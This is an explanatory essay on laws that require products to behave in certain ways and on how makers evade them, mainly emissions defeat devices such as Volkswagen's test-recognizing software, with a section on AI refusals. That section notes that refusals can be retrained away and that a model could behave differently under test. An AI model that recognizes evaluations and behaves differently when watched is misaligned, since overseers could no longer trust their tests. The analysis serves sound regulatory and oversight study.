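# Product behaviors required by law and how manufacturers evade them: from emissions defeat devices to AI refusals

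## What it means for law to require a product to behave in a certain way

A required behavior is something a product must do, or must not do, under a law or a regulator's rule. A new car must keep the pollutants in its exhaust below a limit, and a new television must stay within limits on energy use. Many color copiers will not copy banknotes, and lawmakers have sought to make 3D printers block gun parts in a similar way. Most product law concerns how a manufacturer builds a product and who pays when it injures someone, but these rules also govern what the product does while it runs.

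Manufacturers have sometimes evaded laws that require a product to behave in a certain way while appearing to comply. The best-known example is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that recognized an emissions test. This history is relevant to AI because some lawyers and legislators now want to require models to refuse certain requests, and the company that builds a model can also retrain it.

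### A duty on a person and a behavior in a machine

The law against counterfeiting puts a duty on people, who can obey or disobey it, and the police and courts deal with disobedience afterward. A copier that recognizes banknotes and does not copy them takes that choice away. Legal theorists use the term "technological management" for measures that make a violation impossible or too difficult to be feasible. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) discusses, among other examples, a golf cart whose satellite positioning keeps it from leaving its path.

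The legal scholar Roger Brownsword argues that when technology removes an option, the user no longer faces an "ought", only a fact about what is possible. Ződi and Bódig reply that the "ought" has moved to the people who design, own and operate the technology, and that the law constrains many people indirectly by regulating a few directly. Their account is more useful for a study of evasion because it identifies who can still disobey. The would-be counterfeiter no longer has a choice, but the copier's manufacturer still decides whether to install the detector, how well it works, and whether to include it in next year's machine.

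Unlike the copier, emissions controls do not stop the driver from doing anything. But in both cases the maker owes the duty and the product carries it out, mostly unseen.

### Results and components

A rule can specify the result a product must achieve or the means of achieving it. *Circular No. A-119*, the US government's 2016 policy on technical standards, defines a performance standard as one that states the required results but not the methods for achieving them. A prescriptive standard, which most writers call a design standard, may specify materials or how to build an item. The US limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), the pollutants at the center of the diesel cases, is a performance standard because manufacturers can choose how to meet it. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations*, the limit for diesel cars was 1.25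 grams per mile in the mid-1990s, and Volkswagen later had to certify its Jetta diesel to 0.07. A rule that every diesel car must carry a particular model of filter would be a design standard.

Performance standards vary in how tightly they constrain compliance. In *Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003) give the example of a rule on vegetation beside a railroad. A loose standard would require the railroad to keep the vegetation from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight one would require keeping it at least three feet from the track. The tightest performance standards are effectively the same as rules that prescribe how to comply. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* quotes the White House budget office as calling it "misleading and inappropriate" to speak of a performance standard when there is only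 one feasible way to comply.

Under the 2016 circular, US agencies should prefer performance standards where feasible, for sensible reasons. Firms can look for the cheapest way to achieve the result, and the rule can stay in use after the technology changes. An inspector can check a design standard by opening the hood and looking for the part, but a performance standard requires a test, and a pass then stands in for the result lawmakers wanted. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash conclude from two diesel scandals that performance-based rules "can only be as effective as the tests that regulators devise". *The Law of the Test* (2017), by the same two scholars, goes further and argues that the freedom that lets a firm find a cheap way to comply also lets it find a cheap way to pass the test.

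That is a strong argument for testing well but a weaker one for going back to design standards, because software that controls a component can leave it idle. Someone who inspects the component will find it present and intact, and will see nothing wrong.

Either kind of rule can require a refusal. A law could require that a copier not reproduce banknotes, or that it contain a specified detector. But a refusal is hard to measure when the request it applies to is rare. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead separate standards based on actual measurements, such as continuous monitoring in a smokestack, from those based on predictions, such as computer simulations of a nuclear plant. A machine that must decline a request almost nobody makes is closer to the nuclear plant case. Ordinary use will give few chances to see whether the refusal works, so a checker has to stage them.

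### From rule to road

The U.S. emissions program for cars is the fullest example of how a legal requirement on a product's behavior works over time. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) traces its history.

A legal requirement on how a product behaves starts with a limit and a period over which the limit applies. The Clean Air Act of 1970 covered a passenger car for five years or 50,000 miles, about half of the car's actual life. Congress later doubled that period, and under standards that began phasing in with 2017 models, most makers were expected to certify their cars to 150,000 miles.

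The next step is certification (in Europe, type approval), the official approval that a model meets the rules before anyone may sell it. The maker tests prototypes for emissions and durability and sends the results to EPA, which reviews the application, retests some vehicles, and issues a certificate of conformity. One certificate covers a group of similar vehicles for one model year, so EPA relies on tests of a sample and the maker's assurance that the rest will match. Under the federal regulation, in CustomsMobile's copy of *Compliance with emission standards for the purpose of certification*, the certificate covers only vehicles that are "in all material respects" as the application describes them. Since the Clean Air Act also forbids the sale of a car without a certificate, one undisclosed difference can make every sale of a model illegal. By 2017 the maximum fine was $45,268 per vehicle.

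This is the first point at which the product in use can differ from the tested one. A manufacturer might build production cars with different components from those in the approved cars. Laboratories also measure emissions over a test cycle, a fixed pattern of speeds and conditions, while real roads add heat, cold, altitude and aggressive driving. Emissions under driving conditions outside the cycle are called off-cycle emissions. They can be high without any cheating, simply because engineers designed the car's emission controls around the laboratory test.

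Another gap opens when manufacturers alter approved cars in the middle of a production year. *Addition of a vehicle after certification*, the US rule on these "running changes" in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), only requires a maker to notify EPA by the time it makes the change. The maker may start production once it has determined that the cars still comply, and it may base this on an engineering evaluation without a test. EPA can then demand test data, normally within 30 days, and order the maker to undo the change. By using the procedure, the maker also consents in advance to a recall at its own expense if the cars turn out not to comply.

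Software updates let manufacturers alter products that customers already own. The European Union's 2024 ecodesign regulation, under which it sets energy and durability requirements for products, limits such updates. An update may not worsen a product's regulated performance beyond set margins unless the customer agrees beforehand, and it may never make the product non-compliant. However, performance is measured with the test method used for the original approval. A rule for electronic displays, under the heading *Circumvention and software updates*, also requires the original test standard. An update that worsened performance in people's homes without changing the laboratory result would therefore pass this check and would have to be caught under other provisions.

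The final checks cover products in use. Makers must test customers' cars at low and high mileage, and report defects and warranty claims. EPA also runs its own surveillance tests. If a substantial number of properly maintained vehicles exceed the limit, the agency can order a recall. Wear is the main cause of failure at this stage other than cheating. He and Jin note that makers typically certify new cars at a third to a half of the permitted emissions to allow for wear.

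### Makers, owners and the edge of the rule

Some products fail because somebody meant them to, and it matters a great deal who that was.

Manufacturer circumvention occurs when a product's own maker evades a behavior the law requires. Carmakers usually do this with a defeat device, which is hardware or software that weakens emissions controls in normal use without a permitted reason. The exact legal test varies by jurisdiction. The EU's ecodesign regulation lists a broader range of methods. A product can detect a test automatically and change its performance, or its maker can preset it to perform differently during testing. The maker can also give the laboratory special instructions for altering the product before the measurement. The regulation also bans products designed to get worse soon after they enter service, which a test of a new unit would miss.

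User tampering occurs when the owner or a third party removes or disables a required behavior after sale. A truck owner who pays a garage to strip out the exhaust filter is tampering. US law forbids this too, and EPA describes the ban as applying to "any person". To prevent tampering, a regulator can enlist the manufacturer, who can seal the software or make the part hard to reach. The regulator loses that help when the manufacturer itself is circumventing the requirement, and any locks on the product also keep inspectors out.

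Designing a product to fall outside a law is different from evading the law. Suppose a law covered only copiers above a certain print resolution, and a company sold one that printed just below it. The law would not require any particular behavior from that copier, so there would be nothing to evade. The company may have frustrated the law's purpose, but the remedy is to redraft the law. Real cases are often less clear. A car whose emissions controls work well only in the narrow conditions of the laboratory, but which never detects a test, could count as a lawful design for a badly designed test or as a car with a defeat device, depending on how the jurisdiction has worded its ban.

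### Where an AI model's refusals come from

A chatbot's refusal looks much like the copier's from outside. Inside, it is a different sort of thing.

The developer of a large language model starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and tunes them until the network is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further to change its behavior. Some of this training uses examples of requests paired with good responses, which for certain requests are refusals. In another common stage, the model produces many responses, people or other models score them against written guidelines, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Fine-tuning gives the model a refusal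 disposition, a trained tendency to decline a certain kind of request.

The model has no part that corresponds to the copier's detector. Its tendency to refuse is spread through the same parameters it uses to write poems and correct spreadsheets. Because this is only a tendency, the model may decline one wording of a request and answer another. Many developers add separate filters that screen requests and responses. These filters are more like ordinary components, and the company that runs them can switch them off.

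A developer can later change a model's disposition to refuse by training it on new examples in which it answers what it used to decline. Developers routinely adjust refusals for respectable reasons, for instance when customers complain that a model turns away harmless medical questions. If a developer has published the parameters, outsiders can retrain the model too. If the law required the refusal, removing it would be manufacturer circumvention if the developer did it and user tampering if an outsider did. Each new version of a model is in effect a running change, so a test of the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

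*Law-Following AI*, a law article, comes close to asking the law to require refusals that hold even against the developer. It proposes that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer, should refuse illegal actions even when their principals instruct them otherwise, and it counts developers among the possible principals. If this means only that the model should decline a request from the developer's staff as it would a stranger's, training can plausibly produce that about as well as it produces any other refusal. The proposal could also mean that the refusal must survive the developer's decision to get rid of it, whether by retraining the model or by having it behave differently under test. No known training method can ensure that against a company that holds the parameters and can start again from scratch. Any safeguard would have to come from outside the model, through prohibitions,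 inspections and penalties like those car makers face.

### Five questions for every case

How well such outside pressure works has varied from product to product, and five questions help to explain why.

A legally required behavior can disadvantage a product's user while benefiting other people. For example, making a car's exhaust cleaner can reduce its power and fuel economy somewhat, while everyone who breathes the air benefits.

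Manufacturers have more to gain from evading some requirements than others. A diesel carmaker that cheats on emissions rules can sell a more responsive car, but a copier company would probably earn little from a machine that prints convincing counterfeit money.

Regulators want tests to be repeatable so that they are fair to all manufacturers, and the EU's ecodesign regulation calls for "reproducible methods". The next articles of the regulation include a ban on products that recognize a test. These two provisions are in tension because a test that runs the same way every time is easier to recognize.

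A black-box test covers only a product's inputs and outputs. Inside access means seeing the code, the parameters or the development records, and it is of little use without people who can read them. A former California regulator quoted by He and Jin said it takes four to five years to train staff on cars' on-board diagnostic software.

For six prominent American emissions cases between 1978 and 2015, He and Jin list how each violation was discovered. Two came to light through research-oriented testing by EPA, one through data from routine inspections of cars on the road, one through an EPA investigation, and Volkswagen's through independent road tests that California's regulator followed up. Certification helped reveal only the remaining case, Toyota's. Most of the violations surfaced after the cars had passed certification, but six hand-picked cases prove little about how often certification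 works, especially since a violation that officials catch before sale seldom leads to a famous recall.

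## The first emissions controls and the first defeat devices, 1970 to 1998

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut emissions from new cars by 90 percent by 1975. At the time nobody knew how to build a car that clean, including EPA, which the government created the same year to enforce the law. The agency put most of its early effort into certification, partly to make sure the companies were really trying. Another reason, according to He and Jin, is that the first managers of its vehicle program came from aerospace regulation, which relies mainly on certification. Aircraft makers build each plane by hand, so the plane an inspector examines is much like the ones that carry passengers, whereas carmakers build only the prototypes by hand.

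### A fair test that everyone can predict

GAO, the congressional audit office, described EPA's early testing process in 1972. A carmaker told EPA which models it planned to sell, and EPA sorted them into families with similar engines and chose the cars to test. The carmaker drove one group of prototypes for 4,000 miles to measure emissions once the engines had broken in, and a smaller group for 50,000 miles to see how fast the controls wore out. EPA tested the first group at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, but relied on the carmaker's data for the second group at most checkpoints.

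Only ten EPA employees were directly responsible for certifying passenger cars, and none was assigned to watch companies run their tests. That May, Ford had withdrawn four applications after its top managers learned that staff had been doing unauthorized maintenance on the prototypes. EPA officials told GAO that they had no practical way to detect such work by looking at a car. But Ford's staff had recorded all of it in the vehicle logs and the company's computer system, where a visiting inspector might well have found it.

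During the test cycle, the car sits on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it in place while its wheels turn. The standard American cycle, FTP-75, imitates a city route with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour.

EPA had good reasons to want the same test for everyone. In the early 1970s its engineers tested more than a thousand cars already on the road, and a number of them failed. But the engineers had kept poor records of how well owners had maintained the cars, and manufacturers made clear they would challenge the data. According to He and Jin, the data were too weak to take to court. A fixed cycle under controlled conditions removes many of these arguments, because a company cannot blame the weather or the hills, and an independent laboratory can repeat the measurement.

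But the company can also repeat the measurement as often as it likes before EPA sees the car. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues) notes that publishing the exact test conditions lets manufacturers adjust a car's behavior to them, a practice known as "cycle beating". This can be done without sophisticated software, using a switch and a simple sensor that detects a single difference between the laboratory and the road.

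### What counts as a defeat device

The current US definition of a defeat device for cars and light trucks is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, at section 86.1803-01 of title 40. It builds on a broader category, the auxiliary emission control device, which is any element of design, including software, that senses temperature, vehicle speed, engine speed, gear or any other parameter to activate, adjust, delay or deactivate part of the emissions controls. Such a device is not suspicious in itself, since engines need different settings in different conditions.

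An auxiliary device becomes a defeat device if it reduces the effectiveness of the emissions controls under conditions that one can reasonably expect in normal use, unless one of four exceptions applies:

- **Conditions in the test.** The official driving cycles substantially include the conditions in which the device acts. This looks like a loophole, but any extra pollution in those conditions should show up in the test result and count against the limit.
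- **Protection.** The maker can justify the device as necessary to protect the vehicle against damage or accident. European carmakers later relied heavily on a similar exception.
- **Starting.** The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- **Emergency vehicles.** The device keeps an ambulance or fire truck from losing power when something goes wrong with its emissions controls, such as a clogged soot filter. EPA's *Heavy-Duty Highway Program* (2012) made this allowance for heavy diesels.

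This definition doesn't require an intent to cheat or a device that can recognize a test, so an engineer who weakens the controls to solve an ordinary driving problem may have built a defeat device. The federal motorcycle rule, in the copy published by J. J. Keller (2025), keeps an older version of the definition that covers only "normal urban vehicle operation", so a device that acted only at highway speeds might fall outside it.

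EPA could hardly find every auxiliary device in every engine by itself, so the rules require manufacturers to declare them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a manufacturer applying for certification had to describe each auxiliary device in detail and justify each one that made the emissions controls less effective. EPA could reject a justification in light of the technology then available and refuse the certificate. This duty helps prosecutors, because it is easier to show that a company left a device off its list than to prove that the engine didn't need it. It helps much less in finding hidden devices, because the company writes the list and can leave them off.

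### Volkswagen's temperature switches

EPA issued its first guidance on defeat devices in December 1972 and within months was pursuing Volkswagen. The journalists Gardella and Brunker, working from old news reports, describe a complaint about four 1973 models, including panel trucks, station wagons and camper vans. Volkswagen had fitted them with temperature-sensing devices that disabled certain pollution controls and, according to the complaint, had not told regulators. The company paid $120,000 to settle. A document list on the Center for Auto Safety's *Volkswagen Emissions Defeat Devices Violate EPA Emissions Rules* dates the referral to the Justice Department to July 23, 1973, and the settlement to March 13, 1974.

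The test procedure specifies the laboratory's temperature, so a switch that turned off an emissions control in colder air would leave it on throughout every official test, without having to detect the test's speed pattern. Such a switch might also have an innocent purpose, because cold engines are harder to run smoothly. That is why it mattered so much whether Volkswagen had declared the switches. The Center for Auto Safety's *Emissions Recalls* adds that EPA had warned the company about defeat devices in 1972 and sued only after it ignored the warning. The center is an advocacy group that wants car executives jailed, so that detail deserves some caution.

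The payment was small by today's standards but in line with other penalties of the period. GAO reported that Ford had settled for $10,000, or roughly five cents a vehicle, after shipping about 200,000 vehicles to dealers before EPA had certified them.

### The Cadillac chip

After customers complained that their 1991 Cadillacs stalled, General Motors designed a new engine computer chip that added fuel whenever the climate control was on. The extra fuel left less oxygen in the exhaust, and the catalytic converter needs oxygen to turn carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Announces $45 Million Clean Air Settlement with GM* (1995), the EPA measured up to 10 grams of carbon monoxide per mile with the climate control on, against a limit of 3.4.

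In 1995 the official emissions test still ran with the air conditioning off, although nearly every car had it by then. When EPA first developed the test cycle, air conditioning was an expensive extra that few cars had.

The Justice Department attributed the discovery to "routine testing" in the fall of 1993. An account by He and Jin, based on interviews with former officials, traces it to a Cadillac that GM had lent EPA. Congress had ordered the agency in 1990 to make its test more like real driving, and GM lent the car to help it develop new test cycles. The loan suggests that the people who arranged it did not know the car was illegal, but EPA's enforcement office later found records showing that GM technicians had known about the chip's effect on emissions and had concealed it. In a company of GM's size, the people who lent the car may never have heard from the people who programmed it.

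GM denied knowing, when it added the chip, that emissions would exceed the limits, WardsAuto reported. Its defenders said that the cars met every standard on the official test and held valid certificates. The cars did pass the test, but the definition of a defeat device covers normal use, which includes driving a Cadillac with the air conditioning on. Others argued that the chip did less harm than the tests suggested because carbon monoxide is mainly a winter problem. The chip also enriched the fuel when the driver turned on the heat, however, which weakens that argument.

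In a November 1995 settlement, GM agreed to pay an $11 million fine, spend more than $25 million on recalling and repairing 470,000 cars, and put up to $8.75 million into projects to offset the pollution. The government estimated the excess pollution at about 100,000 tons of carbon monoxide. When the recall began, the Department of Justice's *General Motors to Begin Cadillac Recall* (1996) put the number of cars that might be recalled at 587,000. The fine came to about $23 for each of the original 470,000 cars, while the law allowed up to $25,000 per car.

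EPA was already developing supplementary tests for cars when it found the chip, and one of them is run with the air conditioning on. A Cadillac with the same kind of chip would probably fail that test, but the new cycle was as fixed and public as the old one.

### Seven engine makers and the open highway

Heavy trucks had a larger gap between test and road. EPA certified the engine, not the whole truck, and rarely tested engines already in service because removing them from the vehicle was so expensive. The certification test lasted 20 minutes and, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Engine Manufacturers To Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines* (1998), simulated stop-and-go city driving. Long-haul trucks spend much of their time at steady speeds on highways.

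In a diesel engine, fuel-injection timing that saves fuel often produces more NOx. The government alleged that seven manufacturers had programmed their engines to keep NOx down on the test cycle and switch to a fuel-saving mode in steady highway driving. They were Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Navistar, Renault and Volvo, which together held 95 percent of the US market. The case was much larger than the Cadillac case. According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), the companies had sold about 1.3 million of the engines, which emitted up to three times the NOx limit on the highway. In 1998 alone the excess was more than 1.3 million tons, which was six percent of all NOx from cars, trucks and industry, and as much as 65 million additional cars would have produced.

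EPA discovered the problem while researching a new regulation. One of its engineers, Leo Breton, had invented a portable instrument that measured a vehicle's exhaust as it drove. His colleagues attached it to a couple of trucks, drove them around Virginia, and found that the emissions controls behaved unexpectedly. At about the same time, an engine maker that He and Jin do not name told EPA about odd results from its competitors' engines. A manufacturer has an obvious motive for such a tip, since truck buyers care about fuel bills and an engine that complied with the rules would use more fuel than one that evaded them.

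The portable readings were still too imprecise to use in court, so EPA had the manufacturers bring in engines for laboratory testing. It ran the engines on the official cycle and then on slightly altered versions of it, and the results were very different.

The companies continued to deny that they had broken the law, and Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reports their claim that the agency had known about the computer strategies. The government said in the Federal Register (1998) notice for Mack and Renault that the companies had not "adequately disclosed" those strategies. The word "adequately" leaves room for dispute about how much EPA had seen and understood. No court resolved that dispute, because the companies settled without admitting liability. EPA could withhold the certificates for their next engines, so they had little choice but to settle.

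The settlements cost the companies more than $1 billion, but only $83.4 million of that was civil penalties, or about $64 per engine. Most of the rest went toward cleaner engines. The manufacturers agreed to meet the 2004 emissions standards by October 2002 and to recall pickup trucks with the software. But larger trucks already on the road would get the fix only when their owners had the engines rebuilt.

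### Limits without a fixed cycle

The 1998 settlements also introduced the not-to-exceed limit, which caps emissions across a range of engine speeds and loads, including on the road, rather than over one prescribed test cycle. The cap is generally 1.25 or 1.5 times the laboratory standard. If the standard were 2 grams, the cap would be 2.5 or 3 grams, and an engine that emitted three times the standard on the highway, or 6 grams, would fail.

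This makes knowing the test much less useful. A manufacturer can still tune an engine to use up the extra margin, or to pollute more outside the covered range, but there is no single sequence of speeds to prepare for. Improved versions of Breton's instrument made the limit practical to enforce, because testers could now leave the engine in the truck. EPA finalized a general rule in 2005 and made it mandatory in 2007. Manufacturers do most of the testing, and each year EPA can select up to a quarter of a company's larger engine families to be tested. If EPA suspects a defeat device in a heavy engine, the Code of Federal Regulations puts the burden on the manufacturer to show that there is none.

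None of this applied to passenger cars, which is the simplest reason it did not stop Volkswagen from later selling diesels whose software recognized the laboratory test. At about the same time, EPA began to require manufacturers to test customers' cars, mainly to find parts that wore out. Those tests could miss a defeat device, because a car that recognizes the laboratory cycle can pass it at both 10,000 and 90,000 miles.

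The law was only partly to blame. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013) already let EPA look for defeat devices by testing any car on any driving cycle that reflected normal use. The agency also had portable instruments and had seen what they could reveal, but it did not routinely use them on cars. Diesels made up a very small part of the American car fleet, and EPA had limited staff and laboratory time. As The Hill's *Watchdog* recounts, EPA was still relying on older tests, which the software fooled.

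The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) concluded that the agency added effective controls only after uncovering the fraud. The new controls included variations on the standard test cycles, new cycles and on-road measurements, much the same methods that had exposed the truck engines in the 1990s. EPA notified carmakers of the additional testing on September 25, 2015, one week after accusing Volkswagen.

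## How Volkswagen's engine software recognized an emissions test

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a 2.0-liter diesel engine for a new line of cars in the United States, where stricter NOx limits would apply in full to 2007 models. Managers in engine development concluded that they could not build a diesel that both met the limits and appealed to enough American buyers, according to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. So they had engineers design software that recognized the official test and weakened the emissions controls the rest of the time.

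### What it costs to clean diesel exhaust

A gasoline engine mixes fuel with air before a spark lights it. A diesel engine injects fuel into hot compressed air, where it ignites almost at once, before it can mix evenly. Some of the fuel burns incompletely and becomes soot, and the engine also produces a lot of nitrogen oxides (NOx). Each of the usual ways to reduce NOx makes something else worse, as Contag and colleagues explain in their study of the Volkswagen software.

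One method, exhaust gas recirculation, feeds part of the exhaust back into the engine's air intake. It reduces NOx considerably but produces more soot. A particulate filter catches the soot, which the engine has to burn off about every 500 kilometers. This takes 10 to 15 minutes at temperatures the exhaust usually reaches only at full load, so a car that makes only short trips may never get hot enough. More recirculation also wears the filter out sooner. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, while the company had to meet a standard of 120,000.

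A NOx trap stores nitrogen oxides in a catalyst, which fills up within 30 to 300 seconds. The engine cleans the catalyst by running on a richer fuel mixture for 2 to 10 seconds, which uses more fuel and produces more soot.

Urea injection works better than a trap, but it needs a tank of urea solution that somebody has to refill. In the 3.0-liter cars that Volkswagen sold in America, Audi's engineers set the software to inject less urea outside the test. According to the plea agreement, they did this to avoid a bigger tank, which would have taken up trunk space, and to let drivers go longer between service visits. Fortune's *New York Piles on Volkswagen With Another Lawsuit Over ‘Dieselgate’* (2016) reports that New York's lawsuit said the company also wanted to save money.

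Running the emissions controls fully during a half-hour laboratory test adds almost nothing to these costs. Filters wear out and urea tanks run dry over thousands of miles of ordinary driving, so a company that weakened the controls only on the road could avoid nearly all of the expense.

### From engine noise to test cycles

According to New York's lawsuit, Audi engineers working on a large diesel for European luxury cars in 1999 found a way to stop it clattering at start-up. The quieter engine exceeded European emissions limits, so Audi added software to get it through the test and called the result the "Acoustic Function". The lawsuit is one side's account, but Volkswagen's plea agreement confirms that its engineers borrowed the idea from Audi. In May 2006 a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues by email that the function was pure cycle-beating and could "absolutely not be used" in its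 current form in the American cars.

The engine control unit stores a single value that Bosch, which supplied the unit, calls the "customer-specific acoustic condition" in its documents. The customer is Volkswagen. When the value is 1, the engine runs on the settings for a test, and when it is 0, on the settings for ordinary driving.

Contag and colleagues divide any defeat device into two parts. One monitors the car for signs that rule out a test, and the other changes the car's behavior when no test is under way. Volkswagen's software did the monitoring in one place, which produced a value of 1 or 0 that many other parts of the software used.

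When the engine started, the software checked the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the outside air pressure. In one version, all three temperatures had to be between −50 and 140 degrees Celsius, and the pressure had to be at least 795 hectopascals, which is typical at about 6,600 feet, an altitude higher than Denver's. If all four readings were in range, the software set the acoustic condition to 1, so almost every trip began on the test settings.

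From then on, the software checked for conditions that would change the 1 to a 0. Early versions used simple conditions, such as the time since the driver first pressed the accelerator past a certain point, or the number of engine revolutions. Limits like these could plausibly be part of a function that quiets a newly started engine.

A version from May 2007 is much harder to explain that way. It measured how long the car had been moving and how far it had gone, and compared these with pairs of curves. Each pair showed the shortest and longest distances a car following a particular test cycle should have covered at each moment. The gap between the curves allowed for small errors by the technician driving the cycle. Contag and colleagues call each pair a profile. If the car strayed outside a profile, even briefly, the software ruled that profile out for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled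 out every profile, it set the acoustic condition to 0.

Bosch's documents from 2005 and 2006 show no profiles. There were five in May 2007, seven by January 2009, and ten in later software. Several closely followed official test cycles, including the American city and highway cycles, although quieting an engine doesn't require matching a test cycle.

The last three profiles were looser, and one was wide enough to fit ten different official cycles. An ordinary trip could easily stay inside a profile that wide, so the engineers added a check on the steering wheel, which a technician has no reason to turn during a dynamometer test. If the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off center for over a second, the software ruled out the three loose profiles. The other seven still depended on time and distance alone.

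### A test and a commute

Suppose a technician in a laboratory starts a car that has all ten profiles and drives the US city cycle. The cycle covers 11.04 miles in 1,877 seconds, simplified here to one unbroken drive at a steady 21.2 miles per hour. The temperatures and pressure are normal, so the acoustic condition starts at 1. After 10 minutes the car has gone about 3.5 miles, which is about right for the city cycle but too short for the highway cycle, so the software rules out the highway profile. After 20 minutes and about 7 miles, the car is still inside the city profile. The condition stays at 1, and the laboratory measures clean exhaust.

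Suppose the owner of an identical car drives to work. Her trip also begins with the condition at 1. At the first big corner she holds the wheel well off center for two seconds, which rules out the three loose profiles. Then she joins a freeway, and 10 minutes into the trip she has gone 7 miles, about twice as far as a car on the city cycle. By then the software has ruled out the city profile. Once her car has left the remaining profiles too, the condition changes to 0 and stays there until she next starts the engine.

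The change mostly replaced one set of stored numbers with another. For example, the software could correct the small amount of fuel that the engine injects just before the main injection. The correction was a fixed quantity when the condition was 1 and depended on engine speed when it was 0. The condition could also change how much fresh air the engine took in. More fresh air means less recirculated exhaust, so NOx rises, soot falls and the filter lasts longer.

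In Bosch's 2005 documents, only fuel injection functions used the acoustic condition. By March 2009, ten parts of the engine software could use it, including those managing the air supply and the particulate filter. Volkswagen may not have used all of these connections in every car.

### Errors that did not matter much

A driver who goes slowly down a long, straight avenue and stops at every light might stay within the city profile for the whole trip. The software would wrongly classify the trip as a test, and the car would run as cleanly as it did in the laboratory. This error would do Volkswagen little harm, but the opposite error, switching to the road settings during an official test, could have exposed the scheme.

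Contag and colleagues call this a one-sided error. The software treated every trip as a test until it detected something that ruled one out, so the only error it had to avoid was mistaking a test for ordinary driving. General Motors' Cadillac chip had worked the same way, ruling out a test when the climate control was on, because the official test was run with it off.

This made test recognition much easier to build than it sounds. The engineers could make the profiles wide and accept that some customers' cars would run unusually clean. Wide profiles may also have helped the software get past a cautious inspector, since a slightly altered test cycle, like those EPA had used on the truck engines, might still have fit the profile and produced another clean result.

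In 2012 parts began to fail in some of the 2.0-liter cars on American roads. According to the plea agreement, Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long on the test settings, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could take for long. The engineers decided to start the cars on the road settings and switch to the test settings only when the software recognized a test. They also activated the steering check to make recognition more reliable. A senior manager authorized the change in April 2013, and Volkswagen installed it in new cars and later in cars that customers already owned.

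This is the opposite of the starting assumption that Contag and colleagues describe. The two accounts may concern different versions of the software, because the researchers had no Bosch document for the version with the steering check and reconstructed the check from the code. They found it in only four copies of the software, all for the Passat and apparently released on December 3, 2014. They found the date notable because California's regulator was already looking into Volkswagen's emissions. But Volkswagen had approved the steering check in April 2013, almost a year before it learned of the road tests that prompted that inquiry, so worn parts explain the check better than fear of investigators does.

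### Fiat's timer

The diesel Fiat 500X used the same family of Bosch control units but a far simpler method. Contag and colleagues searched its software for the acoustic condition and the profiles but found only a timer.

Bosch's document for the 500X set out two groups of rules for cleaning the car's NOx trap, labeled "homologation cycle" (homologation means official approval) and "real driving". Under the homologation rules, the engine could clean the trap as often as every five minutes, but only during the first 1,600 seconds (26 minutes and 40 seconds) after it started. After that, only the real-driving rules applied, and cleaning became less frequent. The paper describes a reduction in emissions control at that point, although UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017) gives the impression that the controls shut down.

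Fiat sold this car in Europe, where the official test at the time took about 20 minutes. On the US city cycle, the timer would have run out almost five minutes before the end.

A timer misclassifies many more trips than Volkswagen's profiles did, because it counts every short trip as a test from beginning to end. Cars used only for short trips were therefore fairly clean. A timer is also much easier to expose, since a tester only has to drive for half an hour and watch the NOx rise.

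Fiat Chrysler said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test or for running emissions controls only in the laboratory. That could be literally true of a timer, which starts on every trip and detects nothing. But the US definition of a defeat device does not require test detection, and the labels in Bosch's document make it hard to believe that the choice of 1,600 seconds had nothing to do with the test. Contag and colleagues concluded that the logic amounted to a defeat device, though Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged one when they published.

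### Searching 900 copies of the software

To see how widely Volkswagen had used its method, the researchers collected firmware images, complete copies of the software in a control unit. They wrote a program called CurveDiff that analyzes this software without running it. It looks for code that uses the time since the engine started to find a distance on each of two curves, then checks whether the distance driven lies between them. CurveDiff then compares those curves with the published test cycles. Analyzing an average image took less than two minutes, far less than a laboratory test of a car.

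This approach does not depend on what anyone called the function, because a carmaker would struggle to give an innocent reason for curves that follow the official European test.

In their introduction, Contag and colleagues report that they analyzed 926 images and found potential defeat devices in 406. Their detailed results differ slightly, with 924 images successfully analyzed out of 963 tried, and again 406 potential defeat devices. In 73 of those 406 images, every profile contained values that no trip could match, which effectively switched the profiles off. The other 333 had at least one active profile.

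The researchers also checked exhaust gas recirculation, because the presence of the profiles alone does not show that they affected emissions. The acoustic condition could influence recirculation in at least 268 images, and in 247 of these the stored settings changed with the condition. These 247 images are better evidence of cheating than the larger count of 406, because they connect recognizing a test to changing an emissions control.

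The share of Volkswagen's diesels with the device may differ from 44 percent, because the researchers took whatever images they could get, and a single image might run in a handful of cars or in many thousands. Their program could also miss other kinds of defeat device, including Fiat's timer. Felix Domke, one of the paper's authors, later found eight previously unknown defeat devices in a Mercedes E-Class, according to *Diesel emissions scandal 2.0* (2021), a press release from the German environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe.

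Bosch does not publish the documents that describe its software, but car enthusiasts who modify their engines for more power trade them online. The researchers got the documents from such sites, along with files that identify the settings a carmaker can change. They acknowledged that they could not be absolutely certain this material was authentic, but the documents carried Bosch's copyright notice and showed no sign of tampering. The researchers also confirmed that the description of the acoustic condition matched the actual code.

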